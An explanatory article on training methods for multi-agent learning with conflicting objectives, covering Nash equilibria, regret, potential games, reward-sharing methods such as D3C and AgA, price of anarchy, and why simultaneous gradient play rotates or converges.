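# Solution concepts and training methods for multi-agent learning with conflicting objectives

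## Learners, goals and games

Multi-agent learning is the branch of machine learning in which several programs learn in a shared environment and the result for each depends on what the others do. Most of machine learning's best-known successes are on problems with one learner. *Game Theory, Optimization and Multi-Agent Learning*, a programme statement from the Greek research institute Archimedes AI, points out that this is true of speech recognition, translation, image generation and protein shape prediction. Researchers usually write such a problem as one quantity to optimise and solve it with gradient descent. Self-driving cars on the same road, poker programs and automated traders involve several decision-makers, which may have different goals. Researchers disagree about how far the single-learner method carries over to these cases. Stating the disagreement exactly requires terms from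 optimisation and game theory.

### One learner and its loss

A machine-learning model is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters, and a large neural network has billions of them. Training a model requires an objective, which is a number that measures how good any given setting of the parameters is. The objective is called a loss if lower is better and a utility if higher is better, and a minus sign turns one into the other. For a program that labels photographs, the loss might be the average penalty for wrong labels.

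Write $x$ for the list of parameters and $\ell(x)$ for the loss. The gradient $\nabla \ell(x)$ is the list of slopes, one per parameter, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent steps the other way, again and again:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta \, \nabla \ell(x_t)$$

The step size $\eta$ is a small positive number. For example, the loss $\ell(x) = x^2$ has slope $2x$ at $x$. With $\eta = 0.1$ and a starting point of $x = 1$, the parameter moves from 1 to 0.8 to 0.64, and the loss falls from 1 to 0.64 to about 0.41.

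That loss has a single valley, but the loss of a neural network usually has many, so gradient descent may settle in a local minimum, a point lower than everything near it but perhaps not the lowest of all. Engineers trust the method anyway, and MIT's lecture course *Topics in Multiagent Learning* (2023) gives two reasons. Gradient descent provably finds local minima efficiently, and practitioners have found that "local minima are good enough".

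The theorem follows from a limit on how far the loss can fall. If the loss is smooth, meaning its gradient changes no faster than some rate $L$, each step of size $1/L$ lowers the loss by at least $\|\nabla \ell\|^2 / 2L$. If the loss also stays between 0 and 1, it cannot fall by more than 1 in total, so at most $2L/g^2$ steps can start from points where the gradient is longer than $g$. After that many steps, descent must have reached a nearly flat point. Bhatia and Rashtchian (2021), in *ALT Highlights*, report the result in the form Constantinos Daskalakis used in a lecture. A point is good if no other point within distance $\delta$ improves on it by more than $\varepsilon$. As long as $\delta \le \sqrt{2\varepsilon/L}$, the number of steps needed to find a good point grows only polynomially in $L$ and $1/\varepsilon$. This number does not depend on how many parameters there are, which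 is important for models with billions of them.

The guarantee is weaker than it sounds because, within so small a radius, a flat spot on a slope meets the condition as easily as a minimum does. Much of the support therefore comes from the practical finding.

Both the theorem and everyday practice rely on the loss as a measure of progress. The loss decreases at every step and is bounded below, so its current value limits how much further it can fall. Daskalakis (2023), in *How to train deep neural nets to be strategic*, gives this as the reason why a single learner's problem is tractable. There is no such measure when several losses interact, and *On the Impossibility of Global Convergence in Multi-Loss Optimization* (2020) names the search for a replacement as a major obstacle.

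### Games and Nash equilibrium

Game theory is the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on other people's decisions. It dates back to the 1830s, when Antoine Augustin Cournot worked out a theory of competition after watching two rival sellers of spring water. A game consists of a set of agents, each with a set of strategies and a utility function. The utility of agent $i$ is $u_i(x_i, x_{-i})$, where $x_i$ is its own strategy and $x_{-i}$ denotes the strategies of all the other agents.

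Matching pennies is about the smallest interesting example. Two agents, Row and Column, each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails and then show it. Row wins if the coins match and Column wins if they differ. The first number in each cell is Row's utility and the second is Column's.

| | Column: heads | Column: tails |
|---|---|---|
| Row: heads | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Row: tails | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

In a *zero-sum* game, the two agents' payoffs always add up to zero, so one agent's gain is the other's loss. A *general-sum* game has no such restriction, so the agents' interests may partly agree. The usual example is the prisoner's dilemma. In the version in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), two agents who cooperate get 3 each and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0.

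A *best response* is a strategy that gives an agent the highest utility available against what the others are doing. A *Nash equilibrium* is a choice of strategies, one per agent, in which everybody is playing a best response to everybody else. In symbols, $x^*$ is a Nash equilibrium if, for every agent $i$ and every alternative $x_i$,

$$u_i(x_i^*, x_{-i}^*) \ge u_i(x_i, x_{-i}^*)$$

In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is the best response to both cooperation (a payoff of 5 rather than 3) and defection (1 rather than 0). Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, although both agents would prefer mutual cooperation. A Nash equilibrium requires only that no agent can gain by changing its strategy alone, so every agent may still be worse off than under another outcome.

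Matching pennies has no stable cell at all. From heads–heads, Column gains by turning to tails. Row then gains by following to tails, Column by going back to heads, and Row by following again, which returns both to where they began. The way out is to let agents randomise. A *mixed strategy* is a probability distribution over actions. If Row shows heads with probability $p$ and Column with probability $q$, Row's expected utility works out to

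$$(2p-1)(2q-1)$$

and Column's is the negative of that. If $q$ is above one half, Row should always show heads, but then Column should always show tails, so no such $q$ can be part of an equilibrium. The same argument rules out $q$ below one half, and by symmetry it applies to $p$. What remains is $p = q = \tfrac12$, where each agent expects 0 and neither can do better alone.

When Column plays half and half, *every* strategy gives Row exactly 0, so Row has no incentive to choose the equilibrium value $p = \tfrac12$ over any other. Row loses nothing by favouring one action until Column exploits it. The slope of Row's utility with respect to $p$ is therefore zero, and a method that uses only the slope of each agent's own utility has no basis for adjusting $p$.

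John von Neumann proved that an equilibrium exists in two-player zero-sum games with finitely many actions. In 1950 John Nash extended this to any finite game, provided agents can randomize over their actions. In 1965 J. Ben Rosen extended it to what *Certifying Concavity and Monotonicity in Games via Sum-of-Squares Hierarchies* (2025) calls concave games, in which each agent's utility is a continuous and concave function of its own strategy. A function is concave if its graph never falls below the straight line between any two of its points. Rosen's theorem also requires the strategy sets to be closed, bounded and convex, meaning that each set contains the straight line between any two of its points. Utilities tend not to be concave when agents use neural networks.

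### Regret

Agents learn individually, but an equilibrium is a condition on all of them at once. In the MIT lecture notes *Learning in games*, Farina (2024) contrasts the "dynamic and local" character of learning with the static, global character of equilibrium. He approaches learning through hindsight and asks how much better an agent could have done if it had known what it knows now.

Anagnostides, Farina and Zhang (2026), in *Introduction*, the first chapter of their tutorial notes, set the matter up in rounds. In round $t$ the agent picks a strategy $x^{(t)}$. The environment, which may include other agents, then picks a utility vector $u^{(t)}$. In a game with finitely many actions, this vector has one entry per action, and the agent receives the average $\langle x^{(t)}, u^{(t)} \rangle$ of the entries, weighted by its own probabilities. After the round it sees the whole vector. *External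 regret* after $T$ rounds is

$$\mathrm{Reg}(T) = \max_{x} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \langle x, u^{(t)} \rangle - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \langle x^{(t)}, u^{(t)} \rangle$$

The first sum is what the agent would have earned by playing the best single strategy in every round, and the second is what it actually earned. Three rounds of matching pennies, from Row's side, illustrate this.

| Round | Column shows | Row shows | Row earns | "Always heads" earns | "Always tails" earns |
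|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | tails | heads | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| 2 | tails | tails | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 3 | heads | tails | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Total | | | −1 | −1 | 1 |

The best fixed strategy was tails, with a total of 1. Row earned −1, so its regret is $1 - (-1) = 2$, or two thirds per round. Allowing mixed strategies does not change the regret, because a mixture earns a total between those of heads and tails.

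The benchmark deliberately includes only strategies that never switch, although switching sides at the right times would have earned Row 3. It also takes Column's three moves as given, though a real opponent who saw tails three times in a row might well have changed its play. These limits let Row calculate its regret from its own record, without knowing what Column wants or how Column learns. If regret per round shrinks towards zero over time, the agent's strategy is called *no-regret*, meaning that no fixed choice would have earned noticeably more per round.

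### A neural network as a strategy

A mixed strategy in matching pennies is one number, but in a modern system it is more often a neural network. The network's parameters $\theta$ fix a policy, a rule that maps the agent's observations to probabilities over its actions, so choosing the parameters amounts to choosing a strategy. *Reinforcement Learning*, a Princeton thesis (Ding, 2026), shows how the objective changes when there are several agents. A lone agent maximises an expected reward $J(\pi)$ that depends only on its own policy $\pi$. With $M$ agents, each has its own $J_i(\pi^1, \dots, \pi^M)$, which depends on everyone's policy. If the strategies are continuous parameters and every agent's loss has a gradient, the result is a *differentiable game*, and each agent could in principle run gradient descent on its own loss.

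Matching pennies becomes a differentiable game with the smallest network imaginable. Give Row a single parameter $\theta$ and let it show heads with probability $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. Give Column a parameter $\phi$ in the same way. Row's expected utility is then

$$\tanh(\theta/2)\,\tanh(\phi/2)$$

This utility was linear in the probability $p$, but as a function of $\theta$ it is an S-shaped curve. It bends upwards on one side of zero and downwards on the other, so it is not concave unless $\phi = 0$, when it is flat. The half-and-half equilibrium still exists at $\theta = \phi = 0$, but Rosen's theorem no longer guarantees it.

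A game with even one parameter can lack a guaranteed equilibrium, but economists could often rely on the guarantee because the utilities they studied were concave. Bhatia and Rashtchian give the example of a firm that buys $x$ units of material at a price $y$ and earns $g(x) - xy$. This function is concave in $x$ because each extra unit adds less revenue than the one before. The parameters of a deep network have no comparable property. According to *On Tractable Φ-Equilibria in Non-Concave Games* (2024), classical equilibrium theory "quickly hits a wall" in non-concave games, and it is unsettled which outcomes a designer should aim for instead.

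### When learners want different things

Sometimes engineers create a conflict on purpose. For example, they can train an image generator against a detector that tries to tell its output from real photographs, and reward each for beating the other. The game is zero-sum, but the engineers only want a generator that produces convincing pictures.

In other cases the conflict already exists in the world. Two competing shops, for example, may each use a learning program to set prices that increase its own profit. A discount by one shop takes sales from the other, but both earn more, at their customers' expense, if prices stay high, so their interests partly agree.

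Or suppose AI agents bargain for different people. A seller values an item at 60 and a buyer values it at 100. Any price between those values leaves both better off than no deal, but within that range each unit the seller gains is one the buyer loses. Garrido-Merchán classes every market, and every system whose agents have separate owners, as general-sum. Bargaining also has a difficulty that the image generator lacks, because no single engineer has the authority to decide what the pair of agents should maximise.

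A designer may be able to train systems like these by following the gradient of one differentiable objective for the whole system, as with a single model, or may need to choose an agent model, a solution concept and a training algorithm that fit one another. An *agent model* is a set of assumptions about what the agents know, how they learn and what they believe about one another. A *solution concept* is a rule for which joint behaviours count as an acceptable outcome; Nash equilibrium is one of several. A *training algorithm* updates the agents' strategies step by step in response to what they observe.

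*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a model in which each agent keeps separate beliefs about every co-player, expressed as weights on the policies that co-player might be following. A simpler model treats the other agents as part of the environment, which works while their policies stay fixed. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that once the other agents also learn, the environment is no longer fixed, so the usual single-agent convergence proofs no longer hold.

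The same survey gives a reason to think that somebody has to choose a target. It repeats five aims that Shoham and colleagues set out in 2007 for a multi-agent learning algorithm:

- to settle on a fixed strategy when it plays against copies of itself
- to play a best response against opponents who do not change
- to reach an equilibrium
- to secure at least the utility that a Nash equilibrium would give
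- to do well by the group as a whole

No existing algorithm, the survey adds, meets all five in general games.

Daskalakis has argued for the three-part approach for some years. In the 2021 lecture that Bhatia and Rashtchian cover, he expected multi-agent problems to require expert knowledge of the domain to find good models, useful targets and algorithms that reach those targets. *Is There a Framework for Deep Learning in Multi-Agent Settings?*, a listener's notes on a 2022 talk at the Simons Institute, records much the same list. In his 2023 talk, Daskalakis concluded that it is "not clear how to extend" the single-agent method to many agents, but said that this was his opinion and debatable.

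The single-objective approach lets engineers track progress by watching the loss fall and reuse tools that already work at very large scale. How widely it applies depends first on how often the agents' separate goals can be combined into one number without changing any agent's incentives.

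## Reducing conflicting goals to one objective

Goals are easiest to combine in a team whose agents all receive the same reward $u(x)$. Each agent's gradient is then its own part of the gradient of $u$, so training increases the same function whether engineers train the agents separately or together. The agents can still settle on a poor outcome. In an example from Garrido-Merchán, two agents get 8 if both choose action A, 0 if both choose action B and −12 if they choose differently. A pair that has settled on B stays there, because either agent would lower the reward to −12 by switching alone. Conflicting goals don't cause this problem, since a single model can get stuck in a local minimum in much the same way.

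Agents with different rewards may also be climbing a single function, even if nobody has written that function down.

### Potential games

In a *potential game*, one function $\Phi$, the potential, matches every agent's incentive to change its strategy. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley gave the standard definition in 1996. For every agent $i$, any two of its strategies $x_i$ and $x_i'$, and any strategies $x_{-i}$ of the others,

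$$u_i(x_i, x_{-i}) - u_i(x_i', x_{-i}) = \Phi(x_i, x_{-i}) - \Phi(x_i', x_{-i})$$

Equivalently, each utility is the potential plus a term that the agent cannot influence:

$$u_i(x) = \Phi(x) + h_i(x_{-i})$$

A shared reward is the special case in which the extra term is zero. Garrido-Merchán gives an example in which the two agents' payoffs differ. Each cell lists Row's payoff, Column's payoff and the potential.

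| | Column: left | Column: right |
|---|---|---|
| Row: top | 2, 2 (Φ = 0) | 4, 4 (Φ = 2) |
| Row: bottom | 5, 4 (Φ = 3) | 1, 0 (Φ = −1) |

If Column plays left, Row gains 3 by moving from top to bottom, and the potential $\Phi$ also rises by 3. Every move that helps the agent making it raises $\Phi$ by the amount that agent gains. Agents that take turns improving therefore never return to an earlier outcome. They stop at top right or bottom left, depending on where they start, and both are Nash equilibria.

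A potential game remains a potential game when neural networks choose the strategies. The term $h_i$ still does not depend on agent $i$'s parameters, so the same $\Phi$ is a potential when written as a function of all agents' parameters. Concavity can be lost, as in the matching pennies example.

Players can share a potential function even when their interests conflict considerably. *Potential Games* (Yildiz, 2024), a set of MIT lecture slides, includes the prisoner's dilemma and some models of competing firms among potential games.

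### The symmetry test

For a differentiable game, calculus gives an exact test. Stack the agents' gradients, each taken with respect to that agent's own parameters, into one long vector:

$$g(x) = \big(\nabla_{x_1} u_1(x), \dots, \nabla_{x_n} u_n(x)\big)$$

Simultaneous training moves the whole system along $g$. The system is climbing a single function $\Phi$ if and only if $g = \nabla \Phi$. This can be checked with the Jacobian of $g$, the matrix of derivatives of each entry of $g$ with respect to each parameter. If $g = \nabla \Phi$, the entries of the Jacobian are second derivatives of $\Phi$, which don't depend on the order of differentiation, so the matrix is symmetric. Conversely, if the matrix is symmetric everywhere and the parameters can take any real values, integrating $g$ from a fixed starting point to any other point gives the same result along every path, and that result is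 $\Phi$ at the endpoint. *Differentiable Game Mechanics* (Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2019) defines a potential game by this symmetry.

Each agent's own block of the matrix is always symmetric, so the test concerns only the terms that link different agents. For two agents with one parameter each, it requires

$$\frac{\partial^2 u_1}{\partial x_2\, \partial x_1} = \frac{\partial^2 u_2}{\partial x_1\, \partial x_2}$$

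The agents' goals can be reduced to a single objective, called a potential, only if the second agent's parameter changes the first agent's slope at the same rate as the first agent's parameter changes the second agent's slope. In matching pennies these rates are 4 and −4, so no potential exists, and the gradient field rotates around the equilibrium.

Two networks with a thousand parameters each would have to satisfy a million such equations at every point. They will not do so by chance, but the structure of a problem can guarantee it. *Learning Equilibria in Coordination Games via Minorization-Maximization* (Krishnan K.S., Le Cadre and Bušić, 2026) studies agents whose utility is $a_i J(x) + R_i(x_i)$, a weighted common benefit plus a private term. Examples include electricity users with a joint emissions target and robots heading for the same meeting point. Dividing each utility by $a_i$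 leaves that agent's preferences unchanged and gives the potential $J(x) + \sum_i R_i(x_i)/a_i$. When this potential is concave and smooth, its maximisers are exactly the game's Nash equilibria.

*Decompositions and Potentials for Normal Form Games* (Sandholm, 2009) gives a derivative-free test of whether a game with finitely many strategies is a potential game. The test splits the game into component games, one for each set of players, and only that set's choices matter in its component. The original game is a potential game exactly when the players in each set have identical payoffs in their component.

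A game that narrowly fails to be a potential game can still be approximately reduced to one objective. In an *α-potential game*, an agent's gain from changing its strategy differs from the change in $\Phi$ by at most $\alpha$, so at a maximum of $\Phi$ no agent can gain more than $\alpha$ by deviating. *An α-potential game framework for N-player dynamic games* (2024) bounds $\alpha$ by a multiple of the asymmetry in the mixed second derivatives of the agents' objectives. In *Asymmetric Network Games* (2025), where a link can be stronger in one direction than the other, the bound grows with the difference between the two strengths, and $\alpha$ is zero if every link is equally strong both ways.

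Many games are not close to having a potential. In *On the Geometry of Games and their Solvers*, Sun, Ma and Mguni (2026) blended rock-paper-scissors with a potential game in varying proportions. They argue that such in-between games are common in practice. None of the standard algorithms they tested was best across all their games.

### The prisoner's dilemma as a single objective

In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, let Row cooperate with probability $p$ and Column with probability $q$. Row's expected utility is

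$$u_R = 3pq + 5(1-p)q + (1-p)(1-q) = 1 - p + 4q - pq$$

and Column's is the same with $p$ and $q$ exchanged. Row's slope in $p$ is $-(1+q)$, which is negative whatever Column does. Column's slope in $q$ is $-(1+p)$. Both agents lower their probability of cooperating to zero, and each ends up with 1.

The mixed second derivatives of the two players' utilities are both −1, so the game passes the symmetry test. Its potential is $\Phi = -p - q - pq$, and Row's utility is $\Phi + 1 + 5q$. The potential leaves out the $5q$ that Row gains from Column's cooperation because Row cannot influence it. Training by gradient ascent reaches the maximum of $\Phi$, which is mutual defection.

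The sum of the two utilities is a different objective:

$$u_R + u_C = 2 + 3p + 3q - 2pq$$

The sum's slope in $p$ is $3 - 2q$, which is at least 1, and by symmetry its slope in $q$ is also positive. Both agents now learn to cooperate and get 3 each. Either agent would still gain 2 by defecting alone, so the sum, unlike the potential, does not preserve the agents' original incentives.

A designer can also give the agents unequal weights, such as 0.7 for Row and 0.3 for Column.

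| What training maximises | Slope in $p$ | Result | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent's own utility | $-(1+q)$ | both defect | 1, 1 |
| The potential | $-(1+q)$ | both defect | 1, 1 |
| The plain sum | $3-2q$ | both cooperate | 3, 3 |
| 0.7 × Row + 0.3 × Column | $0.5-q$ | only Row defects | 5, 0 |

If Row has weight $w$ and Column has weight $1-w$, the weighted sum of their payoffs is 3 when both cooperate, $5w$ when only Row defects, and $5(1-w)$ when only Column defects. Mutual cooperation therefore has the highest sum only when $w$ is between 0.4 and 0.6.

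An outcome is *Pareto efficient* if no other outcome makes one agent better off without making another worse off. An outcome that maximizes a weighted sum with positive weights is always efficient, because any change that helped one agent and hurt none would raise the sum. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation and both outcomes where only one agent defects are efficient. Mutual defection is not, so it never maximizes such a sum. Efficiency is a weak test of fairness, since it allows a lone defector to get 5 while the other agent gets nothing.

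### Several objectives inside one agent

A single agent can also have conflicting aims. For example, a trading program may have to balance profit against risk. Weighting the aims settles this kind of conflict completely, because there is no other agent that could deviate.

Lin, He and colleagues (2025), in *Game-Theoretic Understandings of Multi-Agent Systems with Multiple Objectives*, study games in which every agent has several objectives, such as two neighbouring traffic lights that each trade total throughput against fairness between queues. They aim for a *Pareto–Nash equilibrium*, in which no agent can improve one of its objectives without worsening another while the other agents keep their policies. These equilibria are exactly the Nash equilibria of the games in which each agent maximizes a weighted sum of its own objectives, for some choice of positive weights. The weighting gives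 each agent a single objective, but the problem is still a game between agents.

### When one developer controls every agent

A single objective is easiest to justify when one organisation builds and runs all the agents. A company with a fleet of warehouse robots can give every robot the fleet's total output as its reward. Because no robot has a separate reward, none can gain by defecting.

OpenAI trained OpenAI Five, a team of five agents that played the video game Dota 2, by blending each agent's reward with its teammates'. A setting called "team spirit" controlled the blend, and OpenAI raised it from 0.3 to 1 during training. At 0.3, an agent's training reward was 76% its own reward and 6% each teammate's. At 1, every agent received the team's average reward.

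Rewarding every agent with the shared total can slow learning, because each agent has trouble telling how much its own action contributed. Engineers can instead reward an agent with the total minus what the total would have been if that agent had taken some default action. Garrido-Merchán proves that the game keeps the same potential and pure equilibria, because the subtracted amount does not depend on the agent's actual action.

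The *price of anarchy* measures how much a developer can gain by taking control. It is the total cost at the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. In a classic example, drivers choose between a road that always takes one hour and a road that takes $x$ hours when a fraction $x$ of the traffic uses it. The second road is never slower, so everybody takes it and the average trip lasts an hour. A planner would split the traffic evenly, which reduces the average to 45 minutes, so the price of anarchy is 4/3. This is the highest possible ratio for any network in which travel times rise linearly with traffic and each driver is a negligible part of the flow. Garrido-Merchán notes that the bound also applies to the average play of no-regret learners. For these routing problems, a developer therefore knows beforehand that selfish training leads to a total travel time at most a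 third higher than under central control. When payoffs are gains, the ratio is inverted, and in the prisoner's dilemma it is 6/2 = 3.

### When agents have different owners

If the agents belong to different people, somebody has to choose the weights. For the seller and buyer with values of 60 and 100, the gains at price $m$ are $m - 60$ and $100 - m$, which always add up to 40. Equal weights therefore favour no particular price, and unequal weights push it to 60 or 100. The product of the two gains is a better objective because it is highest at a price of 80, but both sides would have to accept that formula. Choosing weights is easier when an agreement offers large joint gains. In the prisoner's dilemma, every weighting between 0.4 and 0.6 leads to the same outcome, which both agents prefer to mutual defection.

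Even after the owners agree, something has to keep the agents to the agreed outcome. The usual remedy is to change the payoffs. In the two-road example, a toll of $x$ on the congested road makes its cost $2x$ to each driver, and selfish drivers then split evenly between the roads. Another remedy is to let agents bind themselves. In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025), agents that could make mutual commitments did better, both individually and in total, than agents trained with other methods. *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (2025) studies Braess's paradox, in which an extra road makes everyone's trip longer. A recommender system sent signals to simulated learning drivers and steered them towards the best overall traffic pattern without controlling their choices. All these remedies need some authority or technology that the agents cannot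 bypass, such as a toll collector or a binding contract.

Hidden preferences are the hardest problem. A planner who maximises the sum of utilities has to know them, but a seller who values the item at 60 may claim 80 to get a better price. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism removes the incentive to lie. In this sale, it charges the buyer the seller's stated value, 60, and pays the seller the buyer's stated value, 100. Neither can improve their own price by misreporting, but someone else has to cover the difference of 40.

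Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that when a buyer and seller each know only their own valuation, no mechanism can guarantee efficient trade, a balanced budget, voluntary participation and honest reporting all at once. Gemp, McKee and colleagues (2022) respond in *D3C* that the theorem does not prevent a mechanism from coming close on all four. They also point out that a central planner would have to ask everyone for their preferences again whenever they changed.

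### Methods that mix the agents' losses

An agent's objective can also lie between pure self-interest and the plain sum of payoffs. Suppose each agent in the prisoner's dilemma keeps a share $s$ of its payoff and gives the rest to the other. Row's slope in $p$ becomes $4 - q - 5s$, which is positive for every $q$ as long as $s$ is below 0.6, so each agent can keep almost 60% of its own payoff and still prefer to cooperate.

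Gemp and colleagues' D3C method lets agents find such mixtures as they learn. Each agent divides its loss into shares that add up to 1 and spreads them over the group's objectives, so the total loss stays the same. With three agents, the first might end up minimising $0.9f_1 + 0.3f_2 + 0.5f_3$, where $f_i$ is agent $i$'s original loss. Each agent starts with 99% of its own loss and adjusts its shares to reduce the price of anarchy. Calculating this exactly would require both the best joint outcome and the worst equilibrium, so D3C minimises an upper bound that applies only along the short line between the agents' current parameters and their next ones. Under the resulting rule, an agent keeps its shares while its loss is falling and changes them when its loss rises.

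One test of D3C used a version of Braess's paradox with four drivers. Each driver's trip takes 65 minutes until a new shortcut opens, but then all four take it and their trips lengthen to 80 minutes. Ordinary gradient descent settled at 80 minutes, a price of anarchy of about 1.23, while D3C brought the average price of anarchy close to 1. In a ten-player prisoner's dilemma, ordinary gradient descent provably ends with a total loss 10/9 of the optimum, and D3C reached the optimum over 1,000 runs.

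D3C also affected how agents divided the work. In Cleanup, agents eat apples that grow only if somebody cleans a river. When five agents were trained on the total reward, two became permanent cleaners while the other three ate. Agents trained with D3C took turns, and all five earned something. However, D3C's only formal guarantee that holds in every case is a balanced budget, and its agents sometimes alternated between cooperation and defection in another game, Coins.

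*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) measured how much reward sharing is necessary. Seven agents learned to harvest apples that regrow only if some remain in the patch. Agents trained only on their own rewards stripped the patches bare. When the share of its own reward that each agent kept was lowered from 46% to 33% and then 29%, the group's average total rose from 208 to 295 and then 540. Lowering the share below this threshold brought no further improvement. In the study's version of Cleanup, the threshold was between 25% and 29%. Equal sharing among seven agents would leave each with only 14%. In follow-up runs, agents trained near the threshold did best, ahead of those trained on a full team reward, perhaps because their rewards more clearly reflected their own actions. The exact thresholds are uncertain because each setting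 had only five runs.

In a third game from the same study, about picking mushrooms, the cooperative choice benefited even selfish agents, but only after a long delay, so agents trained in the ordinary way did not learn it. This made the game look like a dilemma when it was not. Poor results among self-interested learners may therefore come from slow learning rather than conflicting goals.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Individual and Collective Objectives in Multi-Agent Cooperation*, mix gradients instead of losses. Their method, AgA, follows

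$$g_c + \lambda\,(g + H_c\, g_c)$$

where $g_c$ is the gradient of the collective loss, $g$ is the stack of the agents' own gradients and $H_c$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the collective loss. The method picks the sign of $\lambda$ so that the last part draws the agents towards stable points of the collective loss and away from unstable ones.

In one test game, two agents can each contribute one unit to a pot that grows by half and is then split equally. The highest possible total is 3. Within 100 training steps, agents following their own gradients averaged 2.32, agents trained on the sum averaged 2.81 and AgA averaged 2.90. The sum has no suboptimal local maxima in this game, so AgA's small lead over training on the sum probably reflects faster learning. AgA also won 92.64% of battles in a modified StarCraft II scenario with ten agents, 23.61 percentage points more than the next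 best method. It led in Cleanup too, but on only three runs and with a collective loss that also rewarded equality, which may explain part of the lead. Each AgA step took 2.7 times as long as an ordinary training step, although AgA needed fewer steps.

In the contribution game, each unit returns 0.75 to the agent that contributes it, so at the joint optimum either agent would gain 0.25 by keeping its unit. AgA can keep both agents at this optimum because the developer applies the same update rule to both. Separate owners would have no reason to accept that rule.

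## Each agent following its own gradient

If nobody has combined the agents' goals into one objective, the obvious way to train them is to let each agent run gradient descent on its own loss, all at the same time. Write $z$ for the parameters of all the agents together, and $\xi(z)$ for the stack of their loss gradients, each with respect to that agent's own parameters. One round of training is then

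$$z_{t+1} = z_t - \eta\,\xi(z_t)$$

Outside potential games, no single quantity has to fall from one step to the next.

### A game that never settles

Suppose one agent controls $x$ and has the loss $xy$, while the other controls $y$ and has the loss $-xy$. This is matching pennies in different coordinates, except that $x$ and $y$ may take any real value. If Column shows heads with probability $(1+x)/2$ and Row with probability $(1+y)/2$, their expected losses in matching pennies are $xy$ and $-xy$. The only Nash equilibrium is at $x = y = 0$.

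The first agent's slope is $y$ and the second agent's is $-x$, so a step of training gives

$$x' = x - \eta y, \qquad y' = y + \eta x$$

The squared distance from the equilibrium becomes

$$(x-\eta y)^2 + (y+\eta x)^2 = (1+\eta^2)(x^2+y^2)$$

With $\eta = 0.1$, the squared distance grows by 1% per step, and after 100 steps the agents are about 64% further from the equilibrium than when they started. They circle it about once every 63 steps. Letcher (2018), in *Stability and Exploitation in Differentiable Games*, works through this game and attributes the divergence to each agent calculating its step as if the other would stay still.

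Smaller steps slow the drift but can't reverse it. With $\eta = 0.01$, the agents take 1,000 steps to turn through about the same angle and end up 5% further out. Even a step size that shrinks towards zero never brings them closer, because the factor $1+\eta^2$ is always above 1. If the agents take turns, so that the second sees the new $x$ before it moves, $x^2 + y^2 - \eta xy$ stays exactly constant and the pair circles forever at roughly the same distance. Forcing the probabilities back into the range from 0 to 1 keeps the agents from escaping, but they still circle.

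*From Scalar Games to Unconstrained Network Zero-Sum Games* (Xue and Bailey, 2026) proves that convergence on two-parameter games can extend to a much larger class. The class consists of networks of agents in which every connected pair plays a zero-sum game, with payoffs linear in each side's parameters. A change of coordinates splits any such network into separate two-parameter games of the form $axy$, each with its own strength $a$. A gradient rule that converges on these small games therefore converges on the whole network, as long as the step size suits the strongest of them. The theorem requires all agents to use the same rule and to have unrestricted parameters, so it doesn't cover parameters that are probabilities.

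### Why the agents go round

The derivative matrix $J$ of $\xi$ explains the circling. For the $xy$ game it is

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

In a potential game this matrix is symmetric. Here the two off-diagonal entries have opposite signs. Letcher and colleagues build their analysis on the fact that any square matrix splits in exactly one way into a symmetric part $S$ and an antisymmetric part $A$:

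$$J = S + A, \qquad S = \tfrac12(J + J^\top), \qquad A = \tfrac12(J - J^\top)$$

Let $u$ be the agents' displacement from an equilibrium. Near the equilibrium, $\xi$ is approximately $Ju$, and a very small step changes the agents' distance from it at a rate that depends on $u^\top J u$. Because $A$ is antisymmetric, $u^\top A u$ is zero for every $u$. The $A$ part therefore moves the agents at right angles to their displacement, around the equilibrium, and only $S$ can move them closer or farther away.

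Letcher and colleagues call games with $S = 0$ Hamiltonian games, after a formulation of classical mechanics. They show that infinitely small training steps in these games conserve $\tfrac12\|\xi\|^2$, much as a planet in orbit conserves energy. In the $xy$ game, this quantity is half the squared distance from the equilibrium.

Opposed interests don't always cause rotation. In another of their examples, one agent's loss is $x^2+y^2$ and the other's is $-(x^2+y^2)$. The game is zero-sum, but the gradient each agent follows depends only on its own parameter, so $A$ is zero and the game has a potential.

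### Monotone games

Most games have both a pull and a rotation. Give each agent in the $xy$ game a small private cost, so that the losses are $xy + 0.05x^2$ and $-xy + 0.05y^2$. Each step now multiplies the squared distance by

$$(1 - 0.1\eta)^2 + \eta^2$$

The pull reduces the distance only if the steps are small. The squared distance falls by about 1% per step with $\eta = 0.1$ but grows by about 3% with $\eta = 0.3$.

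A game is *monotone* if, for any two settings $z$ and $z'$ of the parameters,

$$\big(\xi(z) - \xi(z')\big)\cdot(z - z') \ge 0$$

It is *strongly monotone* if the left-hand side is at least $\mu\|z-z'\|^2$ for some positive $\mu$. For a differentiable game with unrestricted parameters, this means every eigenvalue of $S$ is at least $\mu$ at every point.

Plain gradient play converges in strongly monotone games, and the proof is short. At an equilibrium $z^*$ all the gradients are zero. Expanding the square of $z_t - \eta\,\xi(z_t) - z^*$ gives

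$$\|z_{t+1}-z^*\|^2 \le (1 - 2\eta\mu + \eta^2L^2)\,\|z_t-z^*\|^2$$

where $L$ limits how fast $\xi$ can change. Any step size below $2\mu/L^2$ makes the factor less than 1, so the agents approach the equilibrium from any starting point. In the example with private costs, the limit is about 0.198.

The original $xy$ game is monotone, but with $\mu = 0$, so plain gradient play fails there. Strong monotonicity doesn't require a common objective. The rotation can be much stronger than the pull toward the equilibrium, but convergence is then slower, because the best contraction factor this bound gives is $1 - \mu^2/L^2$.

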